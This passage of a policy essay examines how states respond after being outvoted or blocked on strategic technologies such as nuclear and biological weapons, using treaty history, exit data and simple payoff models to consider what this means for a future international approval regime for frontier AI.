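# Secret programmes and treaty exit by states outvoted on strategic technology

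## What can a state do after it is outvoted on a strategic technology?

Since 1945 governments have used treaties and international bodies to restrain technologies that could decide a war, above all nuclear and biological weapons. This restraint works only if states that could build the technology choose not to. Sometimes a body of states forbids a technology to a member that has the engineers, money and motive to build it anyway. Some of these members have obeyed, some have built in secret or left the treaty, and others have stopped just short of a weapon. Proposals for governments to decide jointly how far artificial intelligence (AI) may advance would create the same situation with a technology that private companies are already building.

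Several of the best-known secret programmes began without any vote, so much of the record does not fit the simple story in which a state loses a vote, resents it and sets up a secret laboratory. "Outvoted" and "blocked" therefore need separate definitions. A state is *outvoted* when it is on the losing side of a formal decision in a body whose decisions bind or condemn it. It is *blocked* when anything, including a lost vote, prevents it from pursuing a technology.

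### Ways of being blocked and ways of responding

Iran recently lost a vote at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites around the world. On 9 September 2026 the agency's Board of Governors resolved by 23 votes to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council (Murphy 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Murphy expected no concrete action from the Security Council, because Russia and China can each veto it and so block the states that want Iran stopped.

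A state that turns nuclear inspectors away also loses its lawful suppliers, because parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) may not provide nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless inspectors can track the material. A state can also be excluded from a group permanently. The NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that had exploded a device before 1967, so India, which first tested in 1974, can never join them. Other states may also use force, as Israel did when it began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025. The United States soon joined in.

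These routes overlap in practice, which makes causes hard to separate. The IAEA Board found Iran in breach of its obligations on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing the country. Anyone attributing a later Iranian decision to the vote would have to show that the bombing alone would not have led to it.

A blocked state has roughly five responses. It can comply, as South Korea did in 1976 when it gave up buying a French plutonium extraction plant under American pressure. It can bargain, including by threatening to leave a treaty. Iranian legislators had drafted several bills on quitting the NPT by late November 2026 and were waiting for the leadership to decide, according to RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). Outsiders cannot yet tell whether the bills are meant as leverage or as a plan to leave.

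An outvoted state can hedge, which means building the ability to develop the technology quickly without yet breaking a rule. Before the attacks, Iran held an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to IAEA figures in Murphy's report. Weapons need roughly 90%, and the stock would be enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The NPT sets no limit on enrichment for peaceful purposes. The Board's finding against Iran instead concerned unexplained traces of uranium at sites Iran had never declared, so a country can hedge with one part of its programme while breaking the rules with another.

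It can break the rules in secret or leave the treaty. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the treaty banning biological weapons and then violated it, as Boris Yeltsin admitted when he was president of Russia. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) lists this admission in a survey of arms and environmental treaties. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited its missile defences, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003.

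### The nuclear bargain and its exit clause

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, divides its members into two classes. Nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which promise in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article III, they also accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In return, Article IV affirms their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

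The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves few decisions to a majority vote. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party then sitting on the IAEA Board, so each of these states holds a veto. Even an approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The main exception was the treaty's duration, which the drafters left for a majority of the parties to decide after twenty-five years. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

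A party can leave the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* under Article X. The text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) gives each party the right to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The withdrawing state makes this judgement itself, and no other party has to agree. It must notify all other parties and the Security Council three months ahead and state what those events are. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) trace the clause to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The NPT's drafters kept the sovereign right to leave and added the requirements to notify the Security Council and give a written statement of reasons.

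Those additions give other governments a warning and a forum, but no power to refuse an exit. They also do not settle what happens when others think the stated reasons are bad. Many parties have never accepted North Korea's exit, the only one so far, as valid.

### How the IAEA Board votes and refers a state

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Under the agency's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The General Conference, which includes every member state, elects another 22 by region. The most technically advanced states therefore always have seats, but they have no veto. Each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need only a simple majority of those present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds of the Board.

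The Board's voting threshold is low. In the September 2026 vote on Iran, Russia, China and Niger voted against and eight members abstained. On the usual reading, abstaining members are not voting, so four votes in favour would have been enough. The sponsors won 23, a majority of the whole Board. Iran held no Board seat and so could not vote, and its mission complained afterwards that the Board had acted without consensus.

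Referral follows a set path in Article XII.C of the Statute:

1. Inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board.
2. The Board calls on the state to put right any non-compliance that it finds.
3. The Board reports the non-compliance to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly.
4. If the state does not correct matters within a reasonable time, the Board may cut off nuclear assistance and ask for equipment and materials back.

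The General Conference can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights, by a two-thirds vote and on the Board's recommendation.

The IAEA Board has treated a non-compliance finding (a formal decision that a state has broken its safeguards agreement) and the report to the UN Security Council as separate decisions, although on paper the first leads directly to the second. A state can bargain in the time between them. The Board found Iran non-compliant in June 2025 and waited fifteen months to refer the matter to the Security Council. In the meantime it adopted another resolution, IAEA (2026), in which it regretted that Iran had still not remedied the breach after a year.

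The IAEA Board's own penalties are mild for a country that no longer depends on the agency's help. Only the Security Council can authorize force or impose sanctions that bind all UN members, and any of its five permanent members can veto either step. A state that loses heavily at the Board can therefore avoid both if one permanent member protects it. States outvoted on nuclear matters have usually been condemned, and much less often forced to comply. Other governments can still cite the Board's legal finding when they act on their own.

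IAEA membership is also separate from NPT membership. A state may leave the agency by written notice, without giving reasons, but its NPT obligations remain.

### The biological ban, which has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) entered into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. It bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, so whether an activity is allowed depends on its purpose. The same fermenter can make vaccine or anthrax, and microbes multiply, so tracking quantities does not work for them as it does for uranium. The convention's exit clause, reproduced in *BTWC Text* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation, repeats the NPT's almost word for word,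 including the three months' notice.

The convention has no equivalent of the IAEA. Its drafters meant it to rest on "national rather than on international means of verification", a phrase from the first review conference quoted in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Feakes 2023). In 2023 its only permanent staff were a four-person support unit. A government that suspects another of a violation may ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the Security Council under Article VI. Britain's 1969 draft would have had the UN Secretary-General investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons, but the final text gave the Secretary-General no such role. *Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2019), a study from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the Security Council's permanent members can therefore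 veto investigations of themselves and their allies.

In 1980 Sweden tried to separate fact-finding from the politics of the Security Council. It got part of what it wanted, a right for any party to call a consultative meeting of experts. Cuba used the procedure in 1997 after accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest. The meeting reached no verdict, but both governments were satisfied with how it went.

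A state with a secret biological programme has to hide it only from foreign spies, while a secret nuclear programme also has to get past inspectors. The BWC also has no standing board that could outvote a member on compliance, so losing a vote like those at the IAEA cannot be what drives its members to cheat. Governments are still negotiating over compliance and verification in a working group on strengthening the convention, which had five negotiating days left after its August 2026 session, according to NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). The group reports to a review conference in 2027.

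### What an approval regime for frontier AI would decide

Under an approval regime, states jointly decide whether to allow frontier AI scale-up, which means training AI systems with more computing power, or to greater capability, than any built so far. The members would have to settle which training runs need permission, who grants it, and when to loosen the rules. Most proposals draw the line with a compute threshold, a limit on the number of computing operations used in training, because training at this scale takes thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, would forbid the largest runs, license a band of smaller ones and give control to a council that starts with the United States and China.

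Such a body would have a harder job than the IAEA Board. The NPT fixed its dividing line once, by a date, and the Board judges only whether a state has kept its agreement. An AI body would have to keep deciding where to draw the line, because better algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same computing power each year, and because most people who propose a limit expect to raise it eventually. Finke, who examines how states might raise it, expects some signatories to worry about the risks much more than others, and proposes that the parties agree on the conditions together so that they are neither too lax nor too strict. Where full agreement looks unlikely, Finke would accept the agreement of a designated subset of the signatories, which means the others could be outvoted.

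A state can be outvoted when it wants to scale up AI and the others refuse, or when it wants a halt and the others approve a training run that it believes endangers everyone. Almost all the nuclear and biological cases are of the first kind, and the options in those cases carry over fairly well to AI. A state that is refused permission to scale up can obey, bargain, prepare, hide a data centre, or leave the treaty and build openly.

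Secret programmes and treaty exit are poorly suited to a state that wanted a halt and was outvoted. Leaving the regime would free it to build the technology it wanted nobody to build, but it would lose its vote on the next training run. Hiding a programme makes sense only if the state has given up on the halt and decided to race. It can still bargain, or develop its own systems as insurance. More dangerously, it can attack someone else's data centre.

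The closest precedent is the non-nuclear states' long-standing complaint that the nuclear powers have not disarmed. They cannot amend the NPT if a nuclear power objects. In 2017, many of them negotiated a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons; Finke counts 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. These states stayed in the NPT and did not secretly build nuclear weapons, but they did not get the disarmament they wanted. It would be rash to expect the same patience from a nuclear-armed government that thought an approved training run might kill its citizens.

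As of December 2026, no intergovernmental body can approve or forbid the scale-up of frontier AI. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission of models trained above a compute threshold, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale within the EU, but developers don't need its permission to begin training. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its forum for governments can only advise and discuss.

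Washington and Beijing, whose consent any such body would need, are at an even earlier stage. They held a dialogue on AI in September 2026 while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). The summit that month ended with no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), though the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree*, 2026). In November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Neither side has explained how that will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

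## When does a state gain by hiding, leaving or complying?

A government that has lost a vote on a technology it wants can comply, build in secret or leave. Its best choice depends on factors such as how good the inspectors are, how harsh the penalty is and how much the technology matters. A small model shows what changes in these factors would lead a state to switch from one choice to another. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from an actual case.

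### Complying or hiding

Suppose the technology is worth W to the state, and the benefits of treaty membership (trade, technical help, restraint by its rivals) are worth B. Building in secret reduces the state's gain by K, because it requires tunnels and front companies and slows the work. Other states discover the programme with probability p. If they do, the state loses the technology and its membership benefits, and suffers a penalty S.

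Complying after a lost vote pays B. Hiding pays W + B if nobody finds out and −S if somebody does, less K either way:

Hiding = (1 − p)(W + B) − pS − K

If W = 10, B = 3, S = 8 and K = 1, complying yields 3 and hiding yields 12 − 21p, so hiding is better whenever p is below 9/21, or about 0.43. The general threshold is (W − K)/(W + B + S).

The threshold rises considerably with the technology's value. If W doubles to 20, the state hides at any p below 0.61. To bring the threshold back to 0.43, the other members would have to raise the penalty from 8 to about 21. A regime that deters cheating over a useful technology may therefore fail to do so when a government thinks the technology will decide the next war.

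### What a lost vote changes

With a 0.5 chance of approval, waiting is worth 8 to the state, which is 3 for complying plus 5 for the chance of approval. If p is 0.3, hiding is worth 5.7, so the state waits. Once it loses the vote, complying is worth only 3, so it hides, even though the inspectors, the penalty and its ambitions haven't changed.

The figure of 8 is a little low because it is calculated for a state that will comply if it loses. A state that plans to hide if it loses gets 13 half the time and 5.7 the other half, an average of 9.35, so it has even more reason to wait.

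A vote can also make hiding harder, because it records that the state wanted the technology and foreign intelligence agencies may watch it more closely as a result. If the vote raises p to 0.5, the expected value of hiding is only 1.5 and the state complies. Whether a defeat leads to a secret programme or prevents one therefore depends on whether the extra scrutiny raises p above 0.43.

A lost vote cannot reduce a member's hope of approval if it never had any. The non-nuclear parties to the NPT are in this position. An IAEA Board vote against one of them can raise p or S, but it closes no lawful route to a bomb, because they never had one under the treaty. If such a state starts a secret weapons programme, the explanation has to lie in the other terms of the model. In an approval regime for AI, a lost vote would close a lawful route to the technology.

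### Starting before the vote

A state might also start a secret programme before the vote, as insurance against losing. Suppose it pays K = 1 to do so, and assume that p is still only 0.3 for this programme, but would be 0.5 for one started after the vote. If the state wins the vote, the programme becomes lawful and the state ends up with 12. If it loses, it keeps the programme concealed and gets 5.7. The average of the two outcomes is 8.85, slightly better than the 8 it would get by waiting and complying after a defeat.

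A chance of about 5% that the programme is discovered before the vote would eliminate this advantage, because discovery would leave the state with −9. Insurance is also not worthwhile for a state that could hide just as well later, or for one that puts its chance of winning above about 73%. It appeals most to a government that expects to lose the vote and face inspectors afterwards. Other members would therefore do better to start looking for secret programmes before the vote than to wait for the result.

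### Leaving openly

A state that leaves the treaty can run its programme openly, but this shows other states what to target. Let x be the chance that they stop the programme by pressure or force, in which case the state's loss is again S. The state gives up B as soon as it leaves, so the expected value of leaving is (1 − x)W − xS, or 10 − 18x. Leaving is better than complying when x is below 7/18, or about 0.39.

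| Chance of discovery (p) | Chance of being stopped after leaving (x) | Comply | Hide | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 5.7 | 4.6 | Hide |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.6 | Leave |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | Comply |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 5.7 | 8.2 | Leave |

If only inspection improves, the state stops hiding its programme and leaves the treaty instead, moving from the first row to the second. It complies only if the other states can also stop an open programme reasonably often.

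Membership benefits deter exit more than cheating, because a state that hides its programme keeps them until someone finds it. Doubling B from 3 to 6 lowers the threshold for leaving from 0.39 to 0.22, but lowers the threshold for hiding only from 0.43 to about 0.38. Generous benefits may therefore persuade an outvoted state to stay in the treaty while doing much less to make it comply.

### Do governments really calculate like this?

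In *On Compliance* (1993), the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states seldom violate treaties wilfully. They reasoned that officials have little time to reassess whether every obligation is worth keeping, and that bureaucracies follow rules by habit. Governments also spend years negotiating a treaty, so its text reflects their interests to some degree. When a state does appear to break its word, the usual reasons are vague language, an inability to carry out the promise, or the time a treaty takes to change an economy.

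Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that the good record of compliance comes from the treaties states choose to sign. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. For them, the important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. Most Cold War arms agreements were shallow in this sense. SALT II, for example, allowed total nuclear weapons to rise by 50–70%.

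Downs and colleagues modelled two states that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. In their model, as the agreed tariff cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a two-period punishment for cheating to hold. Even the threat of permanent punishment can support a cut of only about 37%.

Downs and colleagues' best evidence that governments cheat on purpose comes from the naval treaties between the world wars. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and an Italian cruiser each exceeded their announced size by 20%, which neither a vague treaty nor a shipyard's lack of funds can explain. Downs and colleagues also cite a historian's finding that the United States missed most of the Japanese violations.

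For an outvoted state, I think the argument from consent in *On Compliance* largely falls away.

A state outvoted on a strategic technology agreed to a procedure for making decisions, but may never have agreed to the decision itself. Chayes and Chayes mention treaties whose members can adopt binding technical rules by vote, but those treaties often let outvoted members opt out. An opt-out would defeat the purpose of a rule on strategic technology. Treaty compliance records also look better because states tend to sign only obligations they are willing to meet. That selection disappears when a majority can impose a deep obligation that the outvoted state would never have signed.

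The usual excuses for non-compliance also fit secret weapons programmes badly. Chayes and Chayes themselves observe that every state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Vague treaty language is the exception. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed certain radars only on the edge of a country's territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 km from its border. The United States did not react, and some observers thought this encouraged the Soviet decision to build another at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the border. An outvoted state may likewise begin by testing how loosely it can interpret the wording, especially if the technology has civilian uses.

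Both camps would expect trouble from a state that is repeatedly outvoted, but they differ on the remedy. Chayes and Chayes hold that where violations are endemic, the original bargain probably failed to reflect the interests of those living under it, so they would renegotiate. Downs and colleagues would raise the penalty. They point to world trade, where members who accepted stricter rules in the 1990s also removed the losing party's veto over rulings and made permission to retaliate almost automatic.

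Cheating on trade is relatively easy to deter, though. A state that cheats on tariffs this year still has to trade next year, so other states can punish it later and cancel its gain. If a state secretly develops a technology that gives it a lasting military advantage, the others may no longer be able to punish that state by the time they find out.

### Inspections that reveal too much

An outvoted state might refuse closer monitoring even if it means to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help an enemy attack. If no level of access satisfies both sides, they make no deal. A state that is more skilled in the technology needs closer monitoring, because it could finish a secret programme sooner.

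Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for concealing those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. An outvoted state that turns inspectors away may therefore be hiding a programme or protecting unrelated secrets.

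Exposure of this kind lowers the value of complying and of hiding, since both leave the state under inspection, but does not change the value of leaving. In the third row of the table, the state complies. But if inspections cause a security loss worth 2.5, complying is worth 0.5 and leaving is worth 1, so the state leaves.

Negotiators can sometimes reduce the exposure. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The 1987 treaty relied on narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman argue that without the trade-off, states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. That conclusion depends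 on near-perfect monitoring being possible, even if expensive. The naval treaties give some reason to doubt that it is, because spies could count battleships well enough but could not determine their weight.

Poor monitoring also endangers states that comply. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, modelled a state deciding whether to invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace holds. If the investment may go unseen, the state is tempted to present its rival with a finished weapon. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence.

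A lost vote would sharpen such suspicion, because the rival learns from it who wanted the weapon. If the rival were as likely to attack a state that complied as one that hid a programme, the threat would shrink the difference between complying and hiding without changing which was better. But if the technology would itself deter an attack, the fear of a preventive strike raises W and gives an outvoted state a reason to build that it may not have had before.

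### Hedging, sprinting, sheltering and hiding

Political scientist Vipin Narang asked how states pursue nuclear weapons, where most earlier work had asked why. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, distinguished hedging, sprinting, hiding and sheltered pursuit. His 2022 book, *Seeking the Bomb*, turned these into a sequence of questions, which Shaw (2022), in *Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy*, sets out in a review:

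1. Does the state face an acute security threat? If not, it develops relevant technology and keeps its options open.
2. Does a great power formally guarantee its security? If so, it hedges against losing that guarantee, as Japan does.
3. Do its leaders and main political factions agree on getting the bomb? If not, it hedges until they do.
4. Can other states stop it by force or economic pressure? If not, it sprints openly, as the United States and the Soviet Union did.
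5. Does a major power have reasons to protect it? If so, it builds under that shelter, as Pakistan did while Washington needed its help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. If not, it hides.

In the model, a sprinter has a low x, a sheltered state has a patron who keeps S low, and a hider faces a high x and hopes for a low p. Narang expects many future proliferators to be hiders, because most of the remaining candidates are vulnerable to outside pressure.

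Losing a vote is not part of this sequence. On Narang's account, two states that lose the same vote will behave differently if only one has a protector, and a secure state will not build a bomb out of resentment. A lost vote could still matter indirectly, by uniting quarrelling factions at home or showing a government that its ally will not stand by it.

Shaw's main objection is that Narang studied only states that had explored nuclear weapons, so his theory cannot explain why most states never did. The theory is therefore better at predicting how an outvoted state would pursue the weapon once it wanted one than at predicting whether losing the vote would make it want one.

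A state can also hedge by staying in the treaty while preparing to get the technology. Suppose preparation lowers its payoff by 1 and gives it a 30% chance of getting the technology's full value later. Hedging is then worth 3 − 1 + 3 = 5, which is more than complying, and more than hiding whenever p is above a third. In the second row of the table it is worth more than leaving, so a state that would otherwise have left stays in and prepares. Hedging can also bring immediate benefits. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* lists Argentina, Iran, Germany, Spain and Taiwan among the countries that have used their bomb-making potential to deter threats or gain political leverage.

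### The threat to leave

Leverage can also come from the option to leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that unhappy members of an organisation can leave or complain, which he called exit and voice. He first treated the two mainly as alternatives, but later wrote that they can reinforce each other. Slapin (2009), in *Exit, Voice, and Cooperation*, applied the idea to international organisations and added the threat of exclusion, which other members may use against a state that resists a change.

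In the model, threatening to leave gives a state leverage only when leaving yields more than complying. With x at 0.3, leaving yields 4.6 and complying yields 3, so the other members would have to offer concessions worth 1.6 to keep the state in. With x at 0.5, leaving yields only 1, so they need not offer anything. A secret programme gives no such leverage while it stays secret, and hinting at it would only raise the chance of discovery.

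Other members can usually anticipate a credible threat to leave and may soften the proposal before the vote. States with strong exit options should therefore lose fewer votes than their unpopularity would suggest. The states that do lose will often be those whose threats nobody believed or whose departure the majority was willing to accept. So if the historical record shows that outvoted states rarely leave, this may be because the states most likely to leave got their way before the vote.

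A veto is an alternative to hiding or leaving, because a state that holds one over strategic technology cannot be outvoted. The members it blocks, however, may then face the same choice between complying, hiding and leaving. In the European Union, where treaty changes need every member's consent, small states have used vetoes to override larger neighbours. Slapin finds that threats of exit and expulsion play a greater role in other organisations.

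### The same choice over frontier AI

Aarne and Petrie (2025) built a similar model for AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In the model, two powers have an agreement backed by devices on AI chips that can prove how the chips are being used or block forbidden uses. One power may cheat in secret. Once the other finds out, it abandons the agreement and both race.

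In the model, continued cooperation has a value of 1. Let U be the value of winning the race, d the chance that a race ends in catastrophe for both states, and w the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. The expected value of cheating is U(1 − d)w, so the agreement holds while that is below 1. With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, a state cheats only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 0.74. Quick detection would keep that chance close to 0.5. But if U is 2, the threshold drops to about 0.56.

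How much a state gains by cheating depends on the type of device. If the devices only report how chips are used, a state that cheats gets a short lead, but both sides still have many unrestricted chips and can start racing immediately. If the devices block forbidden uses, cheating is harder, but a state that got round them could pull far ahead while its rival's chips remained restricted.

The model doesn't include states that lose a vote, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that setting the value of cooperation at 1 assumes a very equal agreement. Suppose cooperation is worth only 0.7 to a state that has been outvoted. The threshold then falls from 0.74 to 0.52, barely above the even odds it would have if cheating were detected quickly. The outvoted state is also likely to think AI less dangerous than the majority does, which may be why it voted to go ahead. If it puts the chance of catastrophe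 at 2% instead of 10%, the threshold falls further, to about 0.48, and it would cheat even if it expected the others to find out almost immediately.

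## How often do states leave after losing a vote, and what does it cost them?

Governments threaten to leave international bodies far more often than they leave. The political scientists Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas estimate that governments never carried out about 90% of their threats. For their 2025 book *Exit from International Organizations*, they compiled a record of departures, mainly from press reports, covering 198 states and 534 organisations. Their March 2026 policy brief, *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, counts 488 exits since 1914. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members pushed a state out. The other 387, up to 2022, were withdrawals, or three to four a year worldwide, and the number has not been rising.

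The same two researchers had counted withdrawals between 1945 and 2014 for a 2019 article. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) reused those data in *International Authority, Democracies, and Exit from International Organizations* and reported 188 withdrawals in more than 160,000 member-years, or about one in every 860. A member-year is one state's membership of one organisation for one year. At a constant rate, a state would have roughly a 3% chance of leaving a given organisation within thirty years.

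These figures leave out many arms control agreements, because the data cover only bodies with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and North Korea's from the NPT are therefore missing. Counts of treaty exits are much higher. *Exit from intergovernmental organizations* (Weyrauch 2021) cites the lawyer Laurence Helfer's count of more than 1,500 between 1945 and 2004, but that covers agreements of every kind.

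### Disagreement and lost votes

These researchers measured disagreement by comparing a state's voting in the UN General Assembly with the average for the organisation's other members. None recorded which states lost which votes. Their measure can miss disagreement over the organisation's own subject. Japan votes much like Western European governments at the UN, yet many of those governments opposed it on whaling for decades. A state can also vote far from the average at the UN without having lost any vote in the organisation it leaves.

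States that disagree more with their fellow members are more likely to leave, but nearly all of them stay. Even if all 188 withdrawals had come from the tenth of member-years with the most disagreement, about 99 of every 100 of those member-years would have passed without a withdrawal.

Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild came closest to testing the effect of defeat. They compared organisations that take binding decisions by majority, where a state can be outvoted, with all others. With other factors held at their averages, withdrawal was more than twice as likely from the first group. The effect was clear only for democracies, whose governments must defend unwelcome decisions to their voters. Britain left UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, in 1985 after a majority had rejected its proposals for reform. However, a state can belong to a majority-voting body for decades without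 losing a vote it cares about, so the result concerns the risk of defeat more than defeat itself. Withdrawal would also be rare even at double the average rate, at about one per 430 member-years.

Other tests have produced different results. In *The tyranny of the majority?*, which uses finer data on major organisations, Heinkelmann-Wild and Daßler again found more withdrawals where decisions are made by majority vote. But they found fewer where members delegate tasks to international officials, the reverse of their 2021 result. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report no systematic link between an organisation's authority and withdrawal. They tested authority in general, though, so opposite effects of majority voting and delegation could have cancelled out.

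A powerful member's exit is a much stronger predictor that other states will leave. In the 2021 model, the odds that a state would leave were about 21 times higher in the year after the organisation's largest economy had left. Nationalist governments were not especially likely to leave. The evidence on power is mixed. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that declining states leave more often, because their bargaining position will worsen, while Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found no significant effect of changes in military capability.

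To explain why so many discontented states stay, Weyrauch studied the cabinets of democracies. He counted a state as having an incentive to leave if its UN voting was more than one standard deviation from the average of its fellow members. Coalitions left no more or less often than single-party governments, and the number of parties made no difference. Disagreement among the ministers responsible for foreign and economic affairs, which he estimated from their parties' manifestos, did matter. Wider disagreement made withdrawal less likely when a state had an incentive to leave, presumably because some ministers could block it, but more likely when the state had no such incentive, which Weyrauch attributes to parties with extreme positions forcing the decision on their partners.

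Weyrauch's results suggest that an outvoted democracy is more likely to leave if its leading ministers agree about the defeat. The effect disappeared when Weyrauch measured disagreement among all the coalition parties, so it depends on which ministers are counted.

### What leaving costs

Reputational harm from leaving is easier to find than economic harm. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, a chapter of their book, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas associate withdrawal with worse political-risk ratings and lower investor confidence. States that leave are also less likely to win an elected seat on the Security Council, and other governments are less likely to sign treaties with them.

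The same chapter finds that states leaving economic organisations suffer limited material losses on average. Those with the most to lose probably stay, and those that leave can often get similar benefits elsewhere. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) reviews research on investment treaties, which similarly found that states that left kept most or all of their legal protections because other treaties overlapped with the ones they had left.

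These averages are a poor guide to what happens when a state leaves a weapons treaty. A government that quits an arms agreement may face sanctions or a preventive attack, whereas one that leaves the International Tropical Timber Organization does not risk being bombed. The data contain too few arms-treaty exits to estimate the harm from either sanctions or an attack.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that about half of the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States left UNESCO under President Reagan, returned in 2003, left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026. Returning is fairly simple when the dispute was about budgets or bias. But to return to an arms treaty, a state that had left and then built the weapon would have to give it up or persuade the other members to change the rules.

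### Exit clauses as insurance against defeat

Most treaties include rules for leaving. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a sample of international agreements. Escape clauses, which let a state set aside an obligation without leaving, appeared in 19%. Only 13 agreements, about 6%, had no withdrawal clause, escape clause or expiry date.

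Exit terms vary widely between treaties. A member can leave the International Monetary Fund (IMF) the day it gives notice. Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had to wait three years before giving notice, and withdrawal takes effect a year after that. A state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must go on protecting existing foreign investments for twenty years. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, argue that the strictness of exit clauses in investment agreements depends on how uncertain governments are about their own domestic politics and how much they need to make their promises credible.

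Notice periods matter most where members are tempted to cheat, which Koremenos and Nau (2010) call an enforcement problem in *Exit, No Exit*. A state that must give two years' notice cannot leave to exploit a sudden advantage, because the others have time to prepare. Koremenos argues that such provisions prevent states from using exit opportunistically. The NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention require three months' notice, which is short by this standard.

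Fear of losing votes helps explain why exit clauses exist. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans argue that states expecting to be in the minority demand a right to leave before they agree to join. Among the 264 organisations they examined, 41% of those that decide unanimously had an exit clause. The share was 57% where each state has one vote and a majority decides, and 77% where some states have more votes than others. The IMF is in the last group. When its founders met in 1944, an adviser to the US State Department observed that small nations' right to leave "acts as a brake" on large ones, according to the same researchers' *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*.

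In their model, the threat of exit restrains the majority, which adopts policies that benefit it at the minority's expense but stops just short of driving the minority out. Suppose membership is worth 5 to the minority, and leaving without a legal right to do so would bring a further loss of 3 in penalties and reputation. The majority can then impose losses of up to 8. A free right to leave lowers that limit to 5, and a veto lowers it to zero. An exit clause may therefore protect the minority even if no state invokes it. Daßler and colleagues also report that organisations with exit clauses do not lose members more often than those without.

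This theory fits arms control less well. The model predicts that the founders will grant neither a veto nor an exit right if the first state to defect gains a great deal, but the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention both have exit clauses.

### Three Japanese exits

Japan left three agreements after failing to get what it wanted, though it had lost a vote in only two of those cases. The table compares these exits with the recent departures from the landmine ban, which did not follow a defeat.

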